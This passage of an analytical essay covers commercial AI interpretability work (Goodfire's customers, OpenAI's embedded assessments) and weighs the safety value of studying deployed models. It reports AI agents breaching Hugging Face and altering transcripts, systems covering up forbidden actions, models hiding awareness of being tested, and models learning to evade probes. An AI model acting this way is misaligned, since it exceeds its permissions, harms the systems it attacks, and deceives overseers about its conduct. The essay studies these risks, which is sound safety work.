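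Prima Mente is more like an ordinary customer. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls it one of Goodfire's first customers. Of the three, Prima Mente is also the closest to a drug company, since it has its own laboratory and runs clinical trials of new therapies. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente wanted to decide which biomarkers to test and take into the clinic, learn about disease mechanisms that drugs might target, and get guidance on improving its model. It also had to narrow down the possible signals to move towards approval by the FDA, the US regulator.

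Goodfire's scientists joined Prima Mente's team as it finished training Pleiades. They delivered the fragment-length hypothesis, the 11-input test and some insights for the model's design. The search for drug targets has produced less. Goodfire says only that if experiments confirm the biomarkers, they could help identify some targets. Goodfire published the results on its website, and Prima Mente still uses Pleiades in its clinical study.

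In all three cases, someone was using the model or planned to while Goodfire studied it. These are commercial examples of the complement position, and for Prima Mente, using the model and studying it support each other. A company barred from using Pleiades might still pay for biomarkers, but it would have little reason to pay for a better version of Pleiades.

### Knowledge of the subject or a better model

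Goodfire describes its two main lines of business as scientific discovery and intentional design, its term for understanding a model, correcting its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (February 2026) gives an example of each: the Alzheimer's biomarkers, and a language model whose fabrication rate Goodfire halved by using the model's internals to guide training.

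Most of what Goodfire advertises belongs to the second line. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico, a platform where customers train and debug their models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that one intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as having a second language model judge the outputs, without lowering scores on standard tests. A company can check such a saving against its own bills, whereas the value of a scientific hypothesis may stay unknown for years.

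Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, is an example of a customer with no scientific question. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes a talk in which Mark Bissell of Goodfire used Rakuten's detection of personal data in several languages as a case for reading a model directly.

Scientific customers may also want a better model more than new knowledge. Goodfire advertises another result in which it took a model that proposes new materials and gave it feedback from its own internals. The number of viable candidates with the desired properties rose by about 30%. A chemist who would have had 100 candidates now has about 130, but this benefit comes entirely from using the model's outputs, and the chemist has not learned why any of the candidates should work.

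Goodfire's page for biologists, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, offers three services. One finds biomarkers and mechanisms, one checks whether a model's predictions rest on real biology, and one builds models that are easier to correct. By contrast, two of the three needs Prima Mente listed concerned disease. So there is demand for domain knowledge, but more of the products provide model knowledge.

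Goodfire's funding announcements do not break down revenue between its two lines of business, which would be a better guide than a list of products. Its accounts of the work with Mayo and Prima Mente give no fee either, so they do not show what a customer would pay for a scientific finding alone. Even if a single price were published, it might not show this, because Prima Mente bought a hypothesis and advice on its model together.

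Developers can also get debugging help from organisations that do not depend on activations. Transluce, for example, offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. This may be enough for a customer who only wants to know what an agent did wrong.

### The investors and OpenAI

The large sums that have been publicly reported are investments. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million round in 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Goodfire's announcement that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm B Capital. AI Engineer puts the company's total funding above $200 million.

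The new investors put in $150 million for about 12% of Goodfire (150 ÷ 1,250), and the $1.25 billion valuation applies that price to the whole company. It doesn't measure what customers have paid. The investors were buying a share of whatever Goodfire may earn from all its work, so the valuation is almost no evidence of what the Alzheimer's finding is worth.

OpenAI's interest came from a security problem. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the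 report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale.

This is the clearest available sign that a very large buyer wanted model knowledge, but it is imperfect. The price would have included Goodfire's staff as well as its methods, at a time when companies were competing for both, and a buyer may also pay to keep a supplier away from its rivals.

On November 16, OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire alongside METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. Depending on the assessment, researchers from these groups may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

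Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which its main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

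Goodfire also has a conflict of interest, because one of its shareholders, Anthropic, is among OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules matter more for Goodfire than for a firm that only studied genomes, because details of how OpenAI trains its models would be valuable to Anthropic.

### Which results reach the public

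Customers have good reasons to keep findings private. A company that learns of a promising drug target will want to patent it before disclosing it, and one that learns of a serious fault in its product may prefer to fix it quietly. Much of the detailed published work therefore concerns models whose owners, such as Arc and Ai2, had already chosen to be open. Outsiders will find it much harder to check faults that Goodfire finds in OpenAI's models.

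Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures, because they gain little by announcing that a search found nothing. Suppose 20 companies each test one false lead, using a statistical test that passes a false lead 5% of the time. On average, one will pass. If only that company publishes, readers will see one success and none of the 19 failures, even if every company behaved honestly.

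Goodfire has used its Alzheimer's result as a selling point, although the finding is uncertain. It published the result on January 28, 2026, based on the test on 25 people. Eight days later, it cited the result as a "major finding" when announcing the $150 million round. Its page for life-science customers says that the simple test outperformed earlier classes of biomarker in an independent cohort, but doesn't give the number of people tested.

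Goodfire's longer technical accounts are more careful than its advertising. The original Alzheimer's post reported the intervals and acknowledged possible confounding. Bhalla and colleagues reported that most of their attempts to repair narrow behaviours failed, and Goodfire described its experiments with steering Evo 2 as preliminary. So some disappointing results were published despite commercial interest, but a reader who sees only the sales pages would think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

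Contracts can limit the problem if the parties settle the terms before anyone knows the results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits they worked under. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo must get OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything based only on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

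Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise promises independent findings to both the public and the company after a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role says it will publish what it learns as the work progresses, a weaker commitment than a report with agreed rules on redaction.

Some delay in publishing findings can be reasonable, because it is dangerous to publicise an unrepaired flaw that lets people misuse a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Any such delay would need a deadline to keep it from becoming permanent.

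### Whether paid science helps safety research

Goodfire argues that the same interpretability tools can be used to learn new science from models and to make AI do what people intend. In its funding announcement, it says that work on real models and applications tests its methods as well as supporting the company. A biologist can sometimes check in a laboratory whether an explanation is correct, but a researcher looking for deception in a language model may never find out.

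Some evidence supports this. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models before Goodfire used them on Evo 2, so methods can carry over between subjects. Goodfire has also published research on reward hacking and on tracing harmful behaviour to training data, both directly relevant to safety. But the benefit to safety depends on methods carrying over in the other direction, from science to language models, and there is less evidence of that. For example, a probe that compares a mutated gene with a normal one has no obvious counterpart in the search for a hidden objective in a language model.

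The opposing argument is mostly that there are few experienced interpretability researchers, so a year one of them spends on blood tests is lost to research on deception. Customers also influence which tools a company builds first. A cheaper monitor or a model that proposes more useful materials brings in revenue soon, but few customers will pay for a method of finding objectives that their model may not have.

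Whether a company or a charity produces more safety research depends on how much larger the company can grow and how much of its time it spends on safety. Suppose donations could support 20 researchers who all work on safety, while a company could employ 100 who spend a quarter of their time on it. The company would do the work of 25 full-time safety researchers, five more than the charity. But if ten of its staff had left full-time safety jobs to join, the net gain would be only 15, less than the charity's 20. Goodfire recruited partly from leading AI companies, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind, so some of its safety research probably replaces work that its staff would have done elsewhere.

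The money is less likely to have come at the expense of safety research, because venture capital firms invest to earn a return and would probably not have given most of the $150 million to a charity. Paid work on debugging also overlaps with safety much more than paid work on blood tests does. If Goodfire helps OpenAI detect during training that a model has learned to cheat, OpenAI is paying for safety research directly, although it decides which training runs Goodfire may examine.

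## What safety benefit remains once the model is deployed

Nearly all the interpretability work that companies pay for is on models that people use or plan to use. Its effect on safety depends on which protections people give up by using a model, and on how far studying the model can make up for losing them.

### What study-only use would secure

A model that researchers only study offers four protections:

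1. It takes no actions, so its mistakes cannot directly affect anything outside the laboratory.
2. Nothing selects its outputs for their effect on the people who read them.
3. No user can put it to a harmful purpose.
4. People stand between what it knows and any use of that knowledge. They have to understand a finding before they can apply it, and they can decide not to.

In the online discussion of Hubinger's 2019 post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained why the effect on readers matters. He thought the important safety feature of a microscope is that the system does not model what its outputs will lead to, which rules out manipulation and deceit. Suppose a model predicts how many patients will finish a course of tablets. If training rewards only accuracy, the model gives its best estimate, perhaps 40%, but if training rewards it when patients finish, it will give whatever figure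 encourages them most. Byrnes thought agents can't have this safety feature, because even a robot vacuum has to predict the effects of its movements. A question-answering system may or may not have it, depending on how its developers build it.

Some participants doubted that even training and inspecting a model is safe. One suggested that a very capable system might manipulate the researchers who looked at what it had learned. Byrnes half-joked about burying the computer in a bunker, encrypting the whole training process, cutting the power, and then digging the machine up to inspect it. Even then, a hostile system might have left traps on the hard drive. He considered it an open question whether such a model can be trained safely.

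Those worries concern systems far more capable than a DNA model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a more ordinary danger. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production. The model was still acting, with access to computers, in a test of what it could do, so keeping a model from customers is not the same as only studying it. A developer who wants a model that takes no actions also has to give up such tests, which provide the most direct evidence of how the model would behave.

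### What deployment removes

The loss depends on the model and the job:

| Protection | DNA model that scores variants | Chatbot | Agent with access to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no actions | Kept | Mostly kept | Lost |
| Outputs not selected for their effect on readers | Kept | Lost if people's ratings shaped its answers | Lost |
| No misuse by users | Partly lost | Lost | Lost |
| People stand between knowledge and use | Kept while a doctor decides | Weakened | Lost when it works alone |

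Evo 2 keeps most of the protections even though many people use it. Its scores are estimates, and nobody trained it to please the people who read them. EVEE weakens these protections a little because a language model writes its explanations, and developers usually train language models on people's preferences. The explanations may therefore be more persuasive than the evidence justifies, even if the scores don't overstate it.

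Deployment loses the most safety benefit when the model is an agent, and studying the agent cannot restore that benefit. A probe may detect that an agent is about to do something harmful, but the agent can still act. Study offers partial substitutes for the lost benefit, and each needs its own evidence.

### Catching faults before release

Auditing, which Olah considered the most important use of interpretability, requires knowledge about the model itself. The auditor has to find out whether the model learned the wrong goal, and facts about genes or chess will rarely help with that.

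*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds the condition that the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Suppose that, of every 100 models a developer might train, 80 are sound, 19 have ordinary faults, and one deceives every audit. The audit catches 90% of the ordinary faults, and the developer keeps training new models until one passes. On average, 82.9 of the 100 would pass: the 80 sound models, 1.9 with ordinary faults, and the deceptive one. The chance of releasing a model with an ordinary fault falls from 19% to 2.3%, while the chance of releasing a deceptive one rises from 1% to 1.2%.

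*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that may help with models that hide something. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which penalises descriptions that omit important information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Auditors then know that good behaviour in those tests may not continue outside them.

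*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that the describing model can describe thoughts that aren't there, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, which answers the objection for those cases. The objection would still apply to someone who relied on the descriptions alone.

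Experience with biological models is little help here, because a DNA model doesn't recognise a test and behave better during it, as a general agent might. A general agent may also have no deceptive plans for an audit to find. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) quotes Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has never planned what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, yet might still take the chance if it came. An auditor could then correctly report that the model has no deceptive plans, and the model could still prove dangerous.

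### Flagging bad outputs

Monitoring also requires knowledge of the model. A monitor protects people only while it is running, so its running cost matters. In Wiblin's interview, Nanda described probes that identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when their wording had bypassed the model's normal refusals. Using a second language model for the same job might cost 100 times as much. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if only one request in 10,000 were harmful.

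Monitoring agents is harder. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running at the time. Henry adds that neither METR's 91-page report on the incident nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation" or "interpretability". Investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

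A monitor that reads activations would not depend on what the agents wrote. But there is no evidence that one would have caught this attack. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

There is also less time to check a flag than in biology. A doctor who sees a flag on a variant can order another test before treating the patient. An agent can delete files or contact an outside system within seconds, so a flag prevents harm only if the software holds the action until somebody has checked it. Holding more actions reduces what a company gains from using an agent.

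### People who can overrule the system

A geneticist who knows how a gene works may notice that a model's score for a variant makes no sense. Domain knowledge contributes most directly to safety here, because people need to know a subject to see that a system is wrong about it.

Nobody has yet shown that reading a model's internals makes people better at knowing when to overrule it. The experiment with four grandmasters comes closest, but it counted an answer as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so it tested whether players came to agree with the engine, not whether they knew when to disagree. People may also lose the ability to judge a system's work if they stop doing the work themselves.

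General agents are also harder to check than a variant predictor, which does a single job that one specialist can judge. An agent may write code, draft a contract and plan an experiment, and few people know enough to check all three. Domain knowledge read from a model would have to cover every subject the agent works in. Model knowledge might be more practical here, because a reviewer who knows when an agent tends to fail can concentrate on those cases.

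### Replacing the model in one task

If a distilled model does a task well enough, the large model doesn't need to be run for that task. A formula with 11 inputs takes no actions, does not try to influence its readers and has few other uses, so using it instead restores, for that task, nearly all the protections of studying the large model without deploying it. This benefit depends on domain knowledge, because the formula has to hold for patients regardless of what the large model was doing.

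Replacing the model is also the most limited benefit. If a task accounts for 5% of the model's expected harm, replacing the model in that task removes at most that 5%. Even in the Alzheimer's case, the simple test has not been proven, and Prima Mente still uses Pleiades.

The tasks that are easy to replace are probably not the ones that make general agents dangerous. People want agents because they can handle situations nobody planned for, which no short formula can do. Olah believed that researchers could in principle turn a whole network into readable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. Segerie replied that readable code with GPT-4's abilities would itself be dangerous, because it would be much easier to improve. A company can still let ordinary programs do the routine parts of an agent's work. The agent would then act less often, so each of its actions could get more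 attention.

### Expecting developers to understand their models

Olah also hoped for a change in developers' attitudes. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger relays Olah's analogy with bridge building. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about when someone proposes a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so. Similarly, if developers commonly understood parts of their models, the parts they did not understand might start to look alarming.

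Such a norm would require partial knowledge of the model. It could also spread beyond biology more easily than any particular technique, because an example can change what people expect even if the method behind it works only on DNA.

Company leaders' statements provide some evidence of the norm. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models, but thought it too early to require the tests because nobody could yet say what a law should demand. Companies' actions provide weaker evidence, since they have continued to release models they understand poorly, and the two reports on the Hugging Face incident did not discuss the absence of evidence from activations.

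Companies can also satisfy a norm too easily. If customers and regulators ask only for some explanation, a company can provide one that is appealing but wrong. Segerie worried about "safety washing", in which safety research makes risky development look respectable.

### When understanding leads to more use

Better understanding can make each use of a model safer while increasing the number of uses. Let N be the number of uses, f the share of uses that fail, and c the share of those failures that study catches in time. Then

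expected harm = N × f × (1 − c)

where harm is the number of failures that get through. Without study, c is zero and the harm is N × f. If use grows to N′ because people trust the model more, the harm returns to its old level when

N′ × f × (1 − c) = N × f, or N′/N = 1/(1 − c)

| Share of failures caught | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.67 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
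| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

If studying a model's internals catches half of its failures, doubling the model's use brings the number of uncaught failures back to where it started. With a monitor that flags 80% of errors, use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. But if reviewers overlook half of the flagged errors, only 40% are caught in time, and a two-thirds increase in use cancels it.

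There is reason to expect some growth in the use of AI as interpretability improves. Amodei notes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. Opacity can also be a legal barrier, as in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He presents removing these obstacles as a benefit of interpretability. He also says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, so the company intends wider use.

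The formula treats all failures as equally bad, but the new uses would often be more dangerous than the existing ones. Suppose a model has 100 uses, and understanding it leads to 20 more in which a failure does ten times as much harm. If studying the model prevents half of all failures, expected harm still rises by half, from 100 units to (100 + 20 × 10) × 0.5 = 150, although the number of uses grows by only a fifth.

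Counting failures instead of measuring harm can also exaggerate the benefit of studying a model's internals. Suppose that deliberate deception accounts for 1% of failures and half of the harm, and that study prevents 90% of the other failures but none of the deceptive ones. This prevents 89% of all failures, so use could grow about ninefold before the number of failures returned to its original level. But it prevents only 45% of the harm, so total harm returns to its original level once use grows by a factor of 1.8.

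One reply to this argument is that only growth in use caused by the better understanding counts against the safety benefit. If use would have doubled anyway, catching half of the failures still halves the harm that would have occurred. Companies already use agents widely for software work although nobody can fully explain them, which suggests that opacity is not the main limit on use there. Better understanding is likely to increase use more in medicine, lending and other fields where rules or professional habits require explanations.

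The other reply is that extra use may be worth its risks. A model that reads scans might replace an exhausted doctor or a less reliable program, so total harm to patients could fall even as the harm caused by the model rises. This is a good argument for deploying such a model, but because the benefit comes from using it, the argument does not show that deployment with study is nearly as safe as study alone. Nobody seems to have measured how much interpretability increases use.

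### Faster progress and weaker tools

Olah bet that interpretability does more good than harm, even if it speeds up AI development. His reasoning depends on whether engineers who understand their models can build better ones than automatic trial and error can. If they can, AI will advance faster, but developers will also move towards designs they understand, which he expected to help safety more than the speed hurts it. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up development, and it will still be useful for auditing.

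Olah later added, in the 2019 discussion, that deliberate design was so far behind trial and error as a way to improve models that safety would probably benefit well before capabilities did. He also said nearly all the leading researchers he had interviewed wanted interpretability to tell them how to improve their models. Segerie gave two examples of insights about internals that had contributed to better or faster language models, but has since said he was probably wrong to think the research would be harmful overall, because it had not significantly boosted capabilities. It may yet do so, since Goodfire now sells interpretability partly as a way to build better models.

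A more specific danger comes from using a tool's readings as a training signal. Suppose a probe detects dishonest answers and developers penalise every answer it flags. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing dishonesty in a way the probe no longer detects. Training does not distinguish between the two, because both lower the penalty. In the second case, the model is still dishonest and the probe no longer detects it, but the falling number of flags looks like success.

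The same thing can happen without any tool for reading internals. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training models on examples close to a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. It called such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. One reply to Segerie was that this objection applies to every method of making models behave well, since each has to reward something people can measure. That is correct, but developers can limit the damage by keeping some probes and tests out of training and using them only to check the result.

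### False assurance

People who only partly understand a model can also think they have fixed something when they have not. In Wiblin's interview, Nanda gave the example of researchers who edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work, because the model gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. But if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would also answer Rome. The edit had left the original fact in place and added a signal so strong that it drowned out that fact and much else.

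Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the main risks of interpretability, along with failures in deployment, malicious use of the methods, and the loss of other work the same people could have done. False confidence does most harm when it leads people to drop other safeguards. Suppose behavioural tests catch seven of every ten dangerous models, and an audit of internals catches half of the dangerous models it examines. A company that used both would miss one or two of the ten. If it dropped the tests because the audit seemed more scientific, it would miss five, compared with three if it had used only the tests.

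### Dangerous biological knowledge

Domain knowledge can be dangerous even if nobody deploys the model it came from. Suppose researchers trained a model on viruses that infect people and learned from its internals which changes help a virus evade immunity. Once they published that finding, anyone could use it without the model, and nobody could withdraw it. A company that offers only a model's outputs can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, so for this kind of knowledge, publishing what researchers read from a model could be riskier than deploying the model under supervision. Restricting a model to study protects people only if the researchers also control who learns what they find.

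The developers of Evo 2 addressed this in advance by leaving such viruses out of the training data. Knowledge of a model's internals may help when the training data did include dangerous material. Amodei hopes that looking inside a model will reveal what dangerous knowledge it has and let developers block the tricks users employ to extract it. Nanda thinks current attempts to make models forget such knowledge mostly suppress it rather than remove it, and Shone and Dunlap's tests suggest the same. Another approach, which Anthropic has studied, is to confine hazardous knowledge to separate modules during training so that the developer can switch them off.

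### How much partial understanding is worth

Segerie also argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, and that detecting deception was not feasible. He thought labelling every feature would not help much, because danger comes from combinations of features. For example, a feature for guns may belong to a model that uses guns or to one that recognises them. In his view, even a complete explanation of a model would leave people in danger, just as understanding nuclear weapons has not made them harmless. He preferred governance, behavioural tests, and designs in which models reason in readable English.

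He also rejected microscope AI. He reasoned that a search engine is enough to find knowledge that is already written down, and that finding knowledge absent from the data requires experiments, which only an agent can carry out. He thought a model that could find deep truths in the remaining case, patterns buried in the data, would need more than human genius and would be too dangerous to build. This last step seems mistaken for narrow models. Protein models learned which positions in a chain change together without having the kind of general intelligence that would make them dangerous. The argument is stronger for a general model that can make discoveries in any field.

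One critic answered that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, so researchers should not have to name every benefit in advance. Segerie replied that this argument would justify almost any research. Segerie had quoted Hubinger's doubts, but Hubinger objected that deception looked even harder to deal with without interpretability, since a model can reason deceptively without writing that reasoning down in readable form.

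Later evidence has weakened some of Segerie's case. Teams with sparse autoencoders won the contests to find hidden objectives, and probes detected invented names and dates in long answers much better than measures of the model's confidence did. Segerie has said that sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected. His preferred alternative has also become less reliable, because newer models write down less of their reasoning. But his point about nuclear weapons still stands, because explaining how an agent works does not stop someone from misusing it.

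In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda takes a position between Segerie's and Amodei's. He treats interpretability as one safeguard among several because he expects no current line of research to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. He once thought interpretability had a low chance of enormous success, and now thinks it has a high chance of moderate success. He compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Combining safeguards works well when they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests and hides its intentions might get past several of them at once, and reading activations is most valuable if it still works against such a model.

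In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on safety-related tasks. He cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complicated methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that methods that read internals then have to compete with methods that don't and that take fewer resources, so research survives by scoring well, even if nobody understands the model any better. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts accepts that it may be reasonable to improve models first and explain them later, but thinks people who take this view should hope that somebody else is doing the opposite.

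Nanda's standard is more useful for a company that is already deploying a model, because a safeguard reduces harm only if it works on that model. The critics are concerned about later systems, where today's simple methods may fail and a deeper theory might be necessary.

Amodei was the most hopeful of the three. In 2025 he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also thought that systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, perhaps years before the scan. He proposed export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

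Lindsey reported that by December 2026, AI systems including Claude had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, while researchers were still improving and evaluating the tools for monitoring these systems.
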